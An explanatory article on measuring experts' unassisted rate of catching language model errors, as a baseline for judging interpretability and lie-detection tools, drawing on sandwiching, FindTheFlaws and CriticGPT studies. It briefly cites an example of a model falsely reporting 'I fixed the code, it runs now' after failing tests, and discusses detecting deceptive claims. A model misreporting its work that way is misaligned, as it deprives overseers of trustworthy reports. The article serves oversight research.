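# How often experts catch language model errors unaided, and how to use that rate to judge interpretability tools

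## What is the unassisted detection rate, and why does an oversight tool need one?

The unassisted detection rate is the share of real errors in a language model's output that human reviewers catch with their normal working tools but no help from AI. In the study of human oversight, it serves mainly as a baseline. Researchers are building tools that monitor a model's internal activity as it runs and warn a reviewer when something seems wrong. How much such a tool helps depends on what the reviewer would have caught without it, so the unassisted rate has to be measured.

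A language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, predicting each piece from the text before it. Its output may be an answer to a medical question or several hundred lines of code. If the model has access to other software, its output also includes actions, such as editing a file or sending a message. Wrong output usually reads as smoothly as correct output, which is a large part of why it is hard to check.

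In oversight, a person examines a model's output and decides whether to accept, correct or discard it. This person is often the user. Developers also pay people to judge outputs and then train the model on those judgements, so the model can learn to repeat a mistake that a paid judge approves. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out that human judgement enters at every stage of training and supervision, from choosing the data to auditing the system, and they call its cognitive and social properties "strikingly under-examined". The bottlenecks they name include limited attention and "expertise-limited verification", where the reviewer does not know enough to tell whether an output is correct.

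### What an interpretability tool reads and shows

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at every step. These are the intermediate results between the input text and the output text. They differ for every input, unlike the weights, which are numbers fixed during training. Interpretability is the attempt to work out what activations and weights mean.

One common tool is the probe, a small classifier that reads activations. To build one for truthfulness, researchers collect statements known to be honest or dishonest, record the model's activations on each, and fit the classifier to tell the two groups apart. The probe can then score new text. Other tools use features, which are patterns of activation that researchers have matched to a concept, such as legal language or doubt about a date. A doctor can't use the raw numbers, so the tool has to present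 them in a usable form, such as a warning next to a sentence or a list of the features that were active when the model wrote it. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic research funder, suggests dashboards that show users how truthful a model is being alongside its text.

Interpretability tools are appealing because a model's internals might hold information that its text leaves out. *Red Team*, a March 2026 call for entries to a lie detection competition from Schmidt Sciences, NDIF and Cadenza Labs, gives an example in which a model sees its tests fail and then writes "I fixed the code, it runs now". The statement contradicts what the model apparently believes, and a probe might detect the contradiction.

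Some errors involve no deception. If a model has learned the wrong dose for a drug, the dose it writes matches what it learned, so a probe for lies may have nothing to detect. The error is just as harmful to the patient as a deceptive one. A tool could therefore be very good at detecting deception and still do little for a doctor whose model mostly makes errors of this kind.

### Sixty errors out of a hundred

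Suppose a hospital uses a language model to draft discharge letters, and a batch contains 100 errors. Doctors reviewing the batch with an interpretability tool catch 60. That count alone doesn't show whether the tool helped, because the doctors might have caught as many without it.

A reviewer is whoever checks the output, and is a domain expert if qualified in the field the output is about. The doctors are domain experts on discharge letters, but would not be if the model had written the hospital's billing software. "Unassisted" means without AI or interpretability help, so a doctor who normally has the patient's record and a drug reference open keeps both. A detection is a real error that the reviewer catches, and a miss is one that the reviewer lets through. Some papers call a miss a "false positive", because the reviewer wrongly accepted the output as right. A false alarm is something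 correct that the reviewer marks as an error. Uplift is the change in reviewers' performance that a tool causes, compared with a stated condition without it.

If similar doctors catch 58 of the 100 errors without the tool, its uplift is two errors, which could be luck, and the hospital has paid for the software and for the time doctors spend reading warnings. If they catch 35 without it, the uplift is 25 errors, and the tool is probably worth considerable effort. Doctors with the tool catch 60 errors in both cases, so that figure alone can't show how much the tool contributed. It does show that 40 errors still get through, which is useful to know before anyone relies on the letters.

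A developer cannot tell how much a tool helps doctors from the number of errors it flags by itself, because doctors might have caught the same errors without it. Suppose that doctors alone find 58 of 100 errors and the tool flags 50. If all 50 are among those 58, a doctor who heeds every warning still finds 58, and the uplift is zero. If the 50 include all 42 errors that the doctors miss, doctor and tool together could find all 100. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) makes the related argument that pieces of evidence for an AI system's safety are correlated when they share assumptions, data or human biases, and that an assessment that gets those correlations wrong can fail badly even if each piece is sound.

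Uplift can also be negative. In the hospital, a doctor who has come to trust the warnings may read the unmarked sentences less carefully and miss errors she would have caught on her own. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, asks whether people tend to ignore AI assistance out of overconfidence or follow it uncritically. A higher detection rate isn't always an improvement either, since doctors who start marking every second sentence will find more errors but give their colleagues many more false alarms.

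### Why existing accuracy figures will not do

Measuring the unaided rate is laborious, but it can't be inferred from the model's own error rate, which measures only how many errors there are to find. A model that gets 20 letters in 100 wrong gives its reviewers more to catch than one that gets five wrong, but neither figure shows how many of those errors a doctor notices.

An expert's accuracy at doing a task can differ from the rate at which they catch a model's errors, even though someone who can do a task can presumably check it. Checking can be easier than doing, as when a programmer runs the model's code and sees it crash, but it can also be harder because the reviewer has already seen a plausible answer. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which human-AI teams did worse when the AI presented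 its answer and rationale before the person had tried the problem.

The same paper has a condition labeled "Unassisted Human", in which participants answered multiple-choice questions with no model, web search or other outside resource. They got 57.2% right on MMLU, a set of exam questions that run from high-school to professional level, and 48.6% on QuALITY, where they had five minutes to answer a question about a story of some 5,000 words. Despite the label, these scores are not unassisted detection rates, because participants did not review a model's answers and so had no model errors to catch or miss. The condition is also stricter than normal work, in which people look things up.

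Those accuracies are a poor guide to detection, because they are consistent with a detection rate near zero as well as one near 100%. The model also scored 57.2% when asked the MMLU questions directly, so the person and the model each get about 43 questions in 100 wrong. If they get the same 43 wrong, a person checking the model's answers doesn't know the right answer to any question the model missed, and will catch few errors except by luck. If they get different questions wrong, the person knows the right answer every time the model errs and could in principle catch every error.

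### Sandwiching

Bowman and colleagues wanted to know whether people can supervise a model that knows more than they do, a problem called scalable oversight. This was hard to study in 2022 because no system was yet more capable than people across a broad range of tasks. They used "sandwiching", which the researcher Ajeya Cotra had proposed in 2021. Much of the later thinking about aided and unaided reviewers comes from this approach.

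The idea is to choose a task on which the model is more capable than a typical person but less capable than an expert. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model without any help from experts, including anything experts have written. The experts judge the results only at the end. Cotra's example was whether people without medical training could get GPT-3 to give only sound medical advice, without asking a clinician or opening a textbook. If experts confirmed that they had succeeded, there would be some reason to hope that a similar method would work once no expert knows better than the model.

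The 2022 experiment was a simplified version in which answer keys replaced the experts and participants could only chat with the model. The model had 52 billion parameters and is long out of date. With its help, participants' accuracy rose from 57.2% to 75.4% on MMLU and from 48.6% to 76.8% on QuALITY. The model's best result alone was about 66% on MMLU and 67% on QuALITY, so people working with the model did better than either alone. Each participant answered the assisted questions before the unassisted ones, so any benefit from practice would have made the gain look smaller than it was.

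On MMLU, however, the participants' confidence rose by 26 points while their accuracy rose by 18. Bowman and colleagues also saw participants accept false claims because the model made them sound confident and plausible. These are misses as defined above, but the paper doesn't calculate how often they happened.

Sandwiching compares the same kind of people with and without help, but it doesn't measure how many errors unaided experts catch. Its experts provide the right answers, and nobody counts what they would miss as reviewers. The unaided people are non-experts by design. Bowman and colleagues even left out two of their ten participants for doing too well alone: one scored 84% on MMLU when the others averaged 57%, and one scored 89% on QuALITY against an average of 49%. This made sense for their purpose, since these two already had the skills that the model was supposed to supply. In a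 study of experts, leaving out the people who do best alone would be a serious mistake, because it would lower the baseline and make any tool look better than it is.

### Who is asking for the comparison

In Britain, public money supports research related to this question. The AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund for research on keeping AI systems under control. DSIT's February 2026 press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, put the fund at over £27 million and announced its first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries.

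In the part of the project's agenda on human supervision, UK AISI comes close to asking for an unassisted detection rate without using the term. It wants trials in which human auditors check suspicious AI activity under different procedures, including studies of the uplift and risks from giving them specially built AI tools. Measuring uplift requires a comparison group without the tools. UK AISI also warns that auditors may struggle to stay alert for rare failures when nearly everything they review is fine, and that they will often not know the code they are reading. It mentions interpretability briefly, in a question about trust. People can sometimes judge whether a human expert is trustworthy from surface signs such as tone, even in a field they know nothing about, and UK AISI asks whether similar signals exist for AI models and whether interpretability tools could reveal them.

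These are requests for research, and much of the agenda assumes that the model knows more than the person checking it, which is reasonable to plan for. In a broader agenda, *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), Schmidt Sciences expects direct human oversight to become unreliable as systems approach and pass human performance, because supervisors will be unable to verify the systems' claims or foresee subtle failures in their outputs. But if the unaided rate falls as models improve, a baseline measured one year will be out of date the next.

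Schmidt Sciences made the most explicit demand for a baseline in its spring 2026 interpretability call. It sought methods to detect deceptive behaviour in language models and steer models away from it, defining such behaviour roughly as a contradiction between what a model says or does and what it internally represents as true or best. Successful tools had to "outperform baselines that do not rely on access to weights". The lie detection competition involves a similar comparison. Some teams build collections of model lies and others build detectors, and the organisers want to learn how much access to weights and activations adds to black-box tools, which see only inputs and outputs.

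This is a good standard, and it would expose a probe whose warnings merely repeat what any second model could detect from the text. But the call's baseline is defined by access to weights, not by what an unaided human catches, so the comparison can be made between two pieces of software without a human reviewer. Schmidt Sciences does ask when detection and steering techniques improve "human-AI teams in practice", but the test that a tool must pass does not require anyone to measure how many errors people catch unaided.

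A tool can beat one of the two baselines and not the other. A probe might beat every black-box method at spotting lies and still leave the hospital's doctors catching 58 errors, because they already notice the lies it spots. Or a tool might raise the number of errors the doctors catch from 35 to 60, but the hospital should use a written critique from a second model instead if that raises the number to 65 without access to any model's weights.

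## What counts as an error, and when has an expert detected it?

A detection rate depends on what researchers count as an error and what a reviewer must do to be credited with detecting one. The same review session can yield a rate of 70% or 30% under different definitions, so these choices also affect a tool's measured uplift.

### Responses, claims, steps and spans

Suppose ten discharge letters contain four errors each, and a doctor finds one error in every letter. She has caught 100% of the faulty letters but only 25% of the errors. If the hospital rewrites every rejected letter from scratch, the share of faulty letters she caught is the rate that matters to patients. If it corrects only the errors she marked, the letters go out with 30 errors still in them.

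The whole response takes the least effort to score, since the reviewer gives one verdict on it. A claim is a single statement that can be true or false, and researchers often treat each sentence as one claim. A reasoning step is one move in a worked solution. A text span is any stretch of text that a reviewer highlights, from one digit to a paragraph.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) uses all of these units in five datasets meant for testing oversight methods. The datasets pair difficult questions with long solutions, some right and some wrong. In Adversarial MedQA, clinicians judged a model's whole answers to 319 medical exam questions and described what was wrong with them. GPQA Diamond Plus (graduate-level science) and Modified TheoremQA (mostly mathematics, physics and engineering) record the first wrong step in each flawed solution. For CELS, experts in law, surgery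 and Lojban, a constructed language, checked 452 model-written arguments sentence by sentence. For Python650, programmers judged whether 648 short programs solved their assigned problems, then read a model's arguments about each program and quoted the faulty passages.

Recording only the first faulty step keeps a study from counting one mistake several times. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), scientists questioned a model about papers they had written. One asked about "BVI noise", where BVI stands for blade vortex interaction. The model expanded it as "Boundary Value Problem" and then discussed the wrong kind of sound source. That could count as one error or as several, so a reviewer who caught the wrong expansion and stopped reading would get full credit under the first count but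 only partial credit under the second.

A response can also fail without containing a false claim. Another scientist asked how diffractive optics are made and got a description of their properties and uses. "None of it's wrong," the scientist said, "but it's not the question that was asked." If a study counts only false sentences as errors, this response gives a reviewer almost nothing to catch.

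### What belongs on the list

The reference standard, the list of errors against which researchers score reviewers, depends on who draws it up. In a study by Martin-Boyle and colleagues, two scientists commented on 68 questions and answers, then they and a language model developer labelled the problems that the comments described. They produced 49 different labels. The scientists and the developer had only 20 of these in common, while 15 came from the scientists alone and 14 from the developer alone. In one case, the scientist saw that an answer had left out the main test in a sequence, but the developer recorded only missing detail. The team merged the labels into a schema of 20 error patterns in seven categories: incorrect answers, hallucinations (material the model made up), incomplete answers, misread questions, failures to combine sources, formatting problems and system failures.

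Omissions are the hardest of these to count. When asked how engineers had tested some microphones before using them, the model correctly named four kinds of measurement but left out the calibration settings and the test conditions. The scientists thought the answer was misleading without them. A reviewer can't highlight missing text, and a tool that puts warnings next to sentences has no sentence to mark. To count omissions, the list has to state in advance what a complete answer contains, because otherwise a reviewer could call any answer incomplete.

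Claims that are true but unsupported also need a rule. Suppose a discharge letter correctly says that the patient has never smoked, but the record doesn't mention smoking. This is an error if the letter is supposed to summarise the record, because the model had no basis for the claim and will sometimes guess wrong. The same claim would be harmless in casual conversation. An accurate sentence can also give the wrong impression, and Recchia and colleagues told the CELS reviewers to mark sentences that seemed "true but misleading".

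The severity of errors can matter more than the number caught. A doctor who catches nine misspelt street names and misses one tenfold overdose has a detection rate of 90%. FindTheFlaws partly avoids this problem by focusing on errors serious enough to lead to a wrong final answer, but ordinary letters contain errors of every severity. It seems best to grade severity before the review and to report a separate rate for the errors that could do harm.

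### When the experts disagree

In the surgery part of CELS, two doctors read 2,383 sentences. Both objected to 598, both passed 1,306, and they disagreed on the other 479, or one in five. Two people marking sentences at random would also agree fairly often, so researchers use Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected from chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The doctors scored 0.58, while the programmers who judged whether the Python programs worked scored 0.93, probably because they could test a program, which a surgeon can't do with a sentence about when to operate.

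Recchia and colleagues label the 479 sentences "ambiguous" and leave them out of the scoring. They also exclude 97 of the 319 medical exam questions because neither of two clinicians had chosen the official answer. These exclusions seem hard to avoid, since it would be unfair to mark a reviewer wrong for holding a defensible opinion. But the remaining material is easier than the original. On an early batch of 204 surgery sentences, the two doctors agreed 82% of the time. When three other doctors judged the 168 sentences on which the pair agreed, their majority vote matched the pair's verdict 91% of the time. A detection rate from such a filtered set will tend to overstate reviewers' ability, and researchers should at least report how much they filtered out.

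Some disagreements are about the question rather than the answer. One Lojban expert objected to 18 questions because of a grammatical rule that Lojban speakers dispute. Martin-Boyle and colleagues found answers that interpreted a question differently than the scientist intended, and accepted some of those interpretations as reasonable.

### False statements and deceptive ones

A statement is false if it conflicts with the facts, and deceptive if it conflicts with what the model internally represents as true. An expert can judge whether a statement is false from the text and her usual references, but she can't see what the model represents internally, which may be all that an interpretability tool looks for. The full definition in the Schmidt Sciences call also covers behaviour that involves no false statement, such as leaving out information when the model internally represents that the user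 needs it.

Suppose a model's output contains 100 claims, of which 20 are false. Five of the false claims contradict what the model internally represents, and the other 15 are honest mistakes. The model also states five claims that it represents as false but that happen to be true. Ten claims are therefore deceptive, and five of those are false.

A perfect lie detector flags all ten deceptive claims. Only five of them are false, so when scored against the list of 20 false claims, it catches 25% and raises five false alarms. A perfect fact-checker flags all 20 false claims, but when scored against the list of deceptive claims, she catches five out of ten and raises 15 false alarms. Scoring both against the same list therefore makes at least one look poor, even though both did their own jobs perfectly.

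A study that involves both false and deceptive claims therefore needs a separate list of each. The list of false claims matters most to the hospital, while someone investigating whether a model misleads its developers needs the list of deceptive claims. The list of deceptive claims is much harder to draw up because it requires evidence of what the model represents. That evidence must come from a source other than the tool under test, since otherwise researchers would be comparing the tool with itself.

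### Five standards of detection

Once the list exists, researchers still have to decide what a reviewer must do to get credit. One of the Python650 programs is supposed to print the heights of the three tallest of ten mountains. It skips any height equal to the one before it, so it prints only two numbers if the two tallest mountains are the same height.

Suppose that in one session a programmer reviews 20 outputs, each with one error of this sort. The table applies five increasingly strict standards to her work.

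| Standard | What it means for the mountain program | Outputs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects the output | Judges that the program is wrong | 14 of 20 | 70% |
| Locates the error | Points to the line that skips equal heights | 10 of 20 | 50% |
| Explains the error | Writes that tied mountains go missing | 8 of 20 | 40% |
| Corrects the error | Removes the check, so that ties print properly | 6 of 20 | 30% |
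| Acts on the error | Sees to it that the faulty program doesn't go into use | Not observed | None |

All four percentages describe the same person's performance on the same afternoon, so the results of two papers might not conflict even if one reports that experts caught 70% of errors and the other reports 30%.

The session gives no rate for acting on the error because it ended when the reviewer handed in her comments. At work, someone might notice a problem and let it through anyway because the deadline is close or the problem seems small. The EduPanel study found such a gap between noticing and revising. The order of the standards also has exceptions, since a programmer can sometimes fix a program by trial and error without being able to explain what was wrong with it.

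The right standard depends on how the review is used. Rejection is enough if the hospital rewrites every rejected letter. If a developer trains a model on reviewers' comments, those comments need to be about the real error, so the developer needs location or explanation.

The choice of standard matters even more when judging a tool. If a probe puts a warning next to a suspicious line, a reviewer can get credit for locating the error just by repeating the warning. If our programmer locates 15 of the 20 errors with the probe instead of 10, but still explains only 8, the uplift is 25 percentage points when detection means locating an error and zero when it means explaining one. She may be repeating warnings she doesn't understand, in which case she would also repeat false ones.

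A review form can bias the measurement if it includes the question "Where is the error?", which implies that there is one. To avoid this, researchers can ask reviewers for a verdict first, and for the error's location and their reason only if they reject the output.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reason

In the example, the programmer rejected 14 outputs but located only 10 errors. She rejected the other four for another reason, perhaps a line that was fine or a general feeling that the code looked careless. Someone who rejected all 20 without reading them would score 100% on rejection and zero on every other measure.

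Recchia and colleagues argue that oversight researchers have paid too little attention to this difference, because most studies check only whether the judge reached the right verdict. The table uses their expert baselines to show, for each type of material, how often experts marked a flawed item as flawed and how often their account of the error matched the reference.

| Material | Marked as flawed | Error matched the reference |
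|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical exam questions | 44% | 34% |
| Arguments about Python programs | 92% | 60% |
| Legal arguments, by sentence | 82% | 59% |
| Surgical arguments, by sentence | 90% | 85% |
| Lojban arguments, by sentence | 87% | 87% |

The clinicians failed to catch more than half of the flawed medical answers. Those questions were unusually hard because Recchia and colleagues had chosen them so that the model got four out of five wrong and the first page of a Google search didn't contain the answer. In law and programming, the experts nearly always noticed that something was wrong, but their explanation of the error matched the reference much less often.

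These figures are rough. The medical rates come from 160 and 125 answers. The surgical rates come from only 39 flawed sentences and rely on a majority vote of three clinicians, which is more scrutiny than most documents get. For the Python arguments, the reference is mostly one programmer's comments and the baseline is another's, so some of the gap between 92% and 60% may come from two competent people describing a problem differently.

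Faulty reasoning is especially hard to spot when it leads to a true conclusion. A reviewer who agrees with the conclusion has less reason to recheck the steps. Recchia and colleagues had a model argue for the correct verdict on each of the 648 Python programs, and the programmers found problems in 323 of the arguments. In most of the cases used in a separate test, only one of the two programmers had noticed a flaw. The second programmer's account matched the first's just 26% of the time, although some of the mismatch again comes from differences in how they described the flaws.

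Rejections can also shift with what reviewers expect. Partway through the medical work, Recchia and colleagues told the clinicians that the model got only 20% of such questions right. The clinician who reviewed every question agreed with the model 69% of the time before the announcement and 58% after. The nine others, who split the second reviews among themselves, didn't change noticeably. The questions before and after the announcement were different, so this is only weak evidence, but it is a reason not to rely on rejection alone.

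### Matching a comment to a listed error

If detecting an error requires more than rejecting the output, someone has to decide whether a reviewer's comment refers to the error on the list. For the mountain program, "fails when two heights are equal" clearly does. "Check line 5" gives the location but not the reason, and "edge cases?" could apply to almost any program. Researchers need to decide how to score such comments before reading them, or they may score the group they hope will do well more generously.

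Recchia and colleagues count two explanations as matching only if both explicitly mention the same errors, and the judge may not fill gaps with assumptions. This denies credit to vague comments, but it also penalises experts who write tersely because the point seems obvious to them. OpenAI's CriticGPT study used a narrower test, critique-bug inclusion, which records whether a critique mentions one particular known bug.

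Reviewers may also find a real error that isn't on the list. FindTheFlaws compares each explanation with a single reference explanation, even when several experts each wrote one, so a reviewer who describes a different real problem can be marked as having missed the error. A better procedure is to have an independent expert check such findings and add the real errors to the list used to score every reviewer.

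Even the location of an error can be debatable. For a 2026 conference version of *FindTheFlaws*, which used newer models, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 the correct and flawed solutions to each problem, labelled as such, and asked it to describe the first error. Its answer agreed with the reference for 91% of the TheoremQA problems but only 79% of the GPQA ones. They used a model because a second human expert for every problem would have been too expensive, so these figures don't show how often two people would agree. But they do suggest that a reviewer may not be able to score 100% on the "locates" standard, and that it might sometimes be fair to accept a neighbouring step.

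Matching thousands of comments by hand is slow, so Recchia and colleagues had a Claude model do it. They acknowledge that this model may systematically favour certain ways of describing an error. It was also judging other Claude models. In the 2026 version, the best model's explanation matched the reference for 80% of the flawed medical answers, compared with 34% for the clinicians. Style alone is unlikely to account for a gap that large, but a judge that requires every error to be spelled out may well give more credit to a model's full paragraph than to a clinician's few words.

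In a study of interpretability tools, this bias could be mistaken for uplift. If the tool displays "paediatric dosing" beside a sentence, reviewers will probably borrow the phrase. A model that compares their comments with the list will then find more matches, even if the reviewers would have noticed the same errors without the tool. People who don't know which reviewers had the tool should therefore match at least a sample of the comments to the list by hand.

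### A checklist is assistance

Martin-Boyle and colleagues then tested their schema with ten other scientists at NASA's Langley Research Center, who had between 10 and 45 years of research experience. Each chose three of their own papers, wrote 12 questions about them, and read the model's answers for the first time in a two-hour session. They first commented freely, then went over the answers again with a 34-question checklist based on the schema.

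Without the checklist, all ten scientists noticed places where the model had misunderstood their papers, and eight noticed that an answer had missed the main point. Only one noticed made-up citation details. With the checklist, eight reported finding them, according to the paper's table, although its text names only five. Most didn't think to check the references without the checklist, even though they were reading about their own work and would have recognised a wrong one immediately.

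The study can't show how much of the improvement came from the checklist, because every scientist used it second and no comparison group simply read the answers twice. The study counted how many scientists found at least one error of a given type. These counts don't give a detection rate, because nobody had listed all the errors in the answers. The model was Mixtral 8x7B, a small open model that was already old in 2026, and current models may make different mistakes. The scientists found the checklist tiring, which would make it hard to use every day.

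Even so, the jump for citations is large enough to affect how researchers set up a baseline. If they give the unaided group a list of error types, or a form with a box for each type, they tell reviewers where to look, and the group's score is no longer an unassisted detection rate unless reviewers normally work with such a list. The tool can give reviewers the same kind of hint. A display that labels a sentence "possible made-up citation" prompts the reviewer to check citations in general, and a printed checklist might do that just as well without using the model's activations.

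## Which errors should experts be tested on, and how is the true number known?

To calculate a detection rate, researchers need to know how many errors there were to catch. They know this number if they use planted errors, which they insert themselves. They can also ask reviewers to find natural errors, which the model made in ordinary use, but then nobody knows how many there are.

Suppose a hospital pharmacist takes 50 accurate discharge letters and changes one dose in each. A doctor who finds 30 of the changes has a detection rate of 60%, and the total of 50 is certain because the pharmacist made the changes herself. But her changes may not resemble the errors a language model makes. She might turn 5 mg into 50 mg, while the model might typically list the correct dose of a drug that the patient stopped taking last week. A doctor who is good at spotting the first kind of error could be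 poor at spotting the second.

Letters taken straight from the model contain the kind of mistake experts should be tested on, but the total number of mistakes is unknown. If the doctor finds 30, that could be nearly all of them or only a third.

### How OpenAI planted bugs

OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to write critiques of ChatGPT's code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) compared its critiques with those of human reviewers on two sets of mostly Python answers, one with planted bugs and one with natural bugs.

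For the planted set, OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers. After each edit, the contractor described the bug as if they had just caught it in a code review, and this description became the reference. OpenAI also gave the contractors an AI critic and asked them to confirm that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. This rule made the bugs noticeably harder for both AI critics and the research team to find, even though OpenAI didn't strictly enforce it. McAleese and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell edited code from unedited code. Small classifiers did poorly, which suggests that the edits left no obvious traces.

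This work solved some practical problems. Many of ChatGPT's answers contain no serious bug, so reviewing them reveals little about anyone's ability to find one. Raters also find it hard to notice what a critique has left out, or to confirm an obscure complaint. If they have a description of a known bug, they only have to decide whether the critique mentions it. McAleese and colleagues found that raters agreed more often on that question than on whether a critique was comprehensive or contained nitpicks.

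The human reviewers came from the pool of contractors OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about fifty minutes on each item. They could decline tasks, but declined only 4%. They could also run the code and consult reference manuals, which are roughly a programmer's normal working tools, so the share of planted bugs they caught is an unassisted detection rate. Whether they count as domain experts depends on the item, since McAleese and colleagues noticed that the reviewers sometimes didn't know the Python library the code used.

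Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than these reviewers did. The paper shows this in a bar chart without printing the percentages, so it is better evidence for the ranking than for any exact human rate. The raters didn't know whether a person or a model had written each critique, and nobody rated their own critiques.

McAleese and colleagues attribute the human shortfall mostly to people making fewer comments, gaps in their domain knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs, in that order of importance. A reviewer who makes two good comments and stops gets no credit if the listed bug would have been the third. The models commented more freely, but they also raised many more nitpicks and nonexistent bugs than people did.

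The screening rule put the AI critics at a disadvantage, because it favoured bugs that a critic sometimes missed. They still won, so the rule doesn't undermine the ranking. Screening could do more damage in a study of an interpretability tool. If researchers test their planted errors on a few doctors and keep only the errors those doctors miss, the unaided group will do badly in the main study, and almost any tool will seem to help.

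### Bugs that someone had already caught

The second set came from ChatGPT's ordinary training data. It consisted of programming tasks where the original human rater had given the answer a low score and described a clear problem. These bugs are natural, since ChatGPT made them on its own, but a person had already caught every one.

McAleese and colleagues found that the bugs someone had already caught were less severe than the planted ones, and that people wrote comprehensive critiques of them more often. Raters preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on the planted bugs, but preferred CriticGPT's only 63% of the time on the already-caught bugs. These figures measure preference rather than detection, and the two sets of bugs differ in other ways, but one would expect the models' advantage to be smaller on bugs that people had already caught.

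Suppose a model's code contains 100 natural bugs, half of them easy to catch and half hard. Any reviewer has a 90% chance of catching each easy bug and a 10% chance of catching each hard one. A reviewer will catch about 45 easy bugs and five hard ones, so the true detection rate is 50%.

Now suppose researchers give those 50 caught bugs to a second reviewer of the same ability. She catches 90% of the 45 easy bugs and 10% of the five hard ones, or about 41 in all, so her measured rate is 82%. Her rate is inflated because the test excludes 45 of the 50 hard bugs, which the first reviewer missed.

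The same thing happens with any collection of errors that people have noticed, including user complaints, bug reports and a hospital's file of corrected letters. Such a collection is realistic and has a known number of errors, but it makes human reviewers look better than they are. It could also make a good tool look useless, since it leaves out the errors that only the tool could reveal.

OpenAI also looked for errors that people had missed. McAleese and colleagues took ChatGPT training answers that a first annotator had rated "flawless", most of which weren't code, and ran CriticGPT on them. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, they asked people to review the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of those cases, the reviewers agreed that the answer had a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate test, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique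 and gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time.

The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had already flagged, so the difference between 24% and 6% doesn't measure how much the critic helped. Some reviewers may also have accepted a criticism that was made up. Even so, many answers that one person had rated flawless probably contained serious errors, and none of these could have been in the set of errors already caught.

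Another limit of both sets, according to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), is that the answers were quite short and the work covered only errors a reviewer can point to in one place, whereas real mistakes are sometimes spread across many parts of an answer. In a December 2025 post about a later code reviewer, OpenAI described CriticGPT as designed for simpler tasks and unsuitable for practical deployment. An AI agent can now change many files in one session, and the 2024 results don't show how many errors a programmer would catch in that much code.

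### Does a planted error look like a real one?

Human contractors are expensive, so some researchers have a language model plant the errors. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Imitation* with 257 papers from AI conferences. They made 1,164 altered copies, each with one passage rewritten to contradict something else in the paper. At first they chose sentences at random, but some contradictions affected a central claim in the abstract and others a minor implementation detail. So they had a model map each paper's claims and evidence, and graded every contradiction by its distance from a main claim.

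Teo and colleagues then asked people to judge 50 of the contradictions. They found that 34% didn't fit coherently with the neighbouring sentences, although only 8% sounded obviously AI-generated. A reviewer could therefore notice about a third of these errors without understanding the science, just because they don't fit the surrounding text. Teo and colleagues suspect that contradictions written by people would also disrupt the text, which seems right, since a contradiction has to conflict with something.

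They also tested AI reviewers on real errors, using papers that their authors had withdrawn. Their own system caught more than 70% of the planted contradictions in main claims, where a contradiction counted as caught if any of four reviews found it. On the withdrawn papers, it raised a concern similar to the author's stated reason for withdrawal only 26% of the time and matched the reason exactly 16% of the time.

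Some of that drop is probably because planted errors are easier to find. But the withdrawn papers were mostly in theoretical mathematics and physics, while the system was built for machine learning papers, and some authors gave vague reasons for withdrawing. Someone had already caught the errors in the withdrawn papers too, so errors that no one has noticed in published papers may be even harder to find.

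A planted error can also be unfairly hard to catch. If a researcher changes a number everywhere it appears in a paper, no reader can tell that it is wrong. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 conference submissions and made sure that evidence against each one remained. For example, he changed a reported speed-up from 2.25 to 2.5 times in one place but left the original figure in the results section. He argues that studies with planted errors rarely show that a reader could have detected the errors.

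Two AI models caught 12.1% of Alharbi's errors, and 22.2% when he instructed them to cross-check the paper's claims. Both are older open models, so these rates are a poor guide to current systems. But every error was detectable, so the low rates can't be explained by errors that were impossible to find. Human reviewers might also catch more errors when given this instruction, and people who know that a document contains planted errors may read it differently than they would in their ordinary work.

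### One hundred errors in ten psychology papers

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) has the simplest design of these studies. Litvak planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers and had AI systems, but no people, review them. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with its reasoning set high, caught 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst, a commercial reviewing tool, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93.

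The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak deleted the statements that the authors had registered their plans in advance and had reported all their measures. Without these statements, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and published the ones that worked. Litvak argues, perhaps rightly, that a careful reviewer would ask about this. But many honest papers never contained such statements, and a reviewer can't tell those papers from one whose statements were deleted, so it is debatable whether a reviewer who doesn't mention the omission has missed an error.

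Alharbi's rule of leaving the contradicting evidence in place would exclude this deletion, and probably most other omissions. That would be a mistake for a hospital, because an allergy missing from a discharge letter may be the most dangerous error in it. A better solution is to give reviewers the document that the output should reflect. A doctor with the patient's record open can see that the letter omits the allergy, so failing to notice the omission clearly counts as a miss.

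Litvak's first errors were too easy for the AI models to find, so the test wasn't useful. He made the errors subtler over several rounds, partly by deleting text instead of changing it. The score of 71 depends on the difficulty he settled on. Another researcher could write 100 errors of which the same system would catch 95, or 20. Planted errors are therefore much better for comparing two groups on the same material than for estimating how many natural errors either group would catch.

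An expert's overall catch rate also depends on the mix of errors. Litvak spread his errors evenly across the categories of a long list of things that go wrong in psychology papers, because nobody knows how common each is in practice. Suppose an expert catches 90% of wrong numbers and 20% of omissions. If half the planted errors are omissions and the rest are wrong numbers, she scores 55%. If three quarters of the model's natural errors are omissions, she will catch only about 38% of them all at work, even though her rate for each type is the same. Reporting a rate for each type lets other researchers reweight the results when they learn how often the model makes each type of error.

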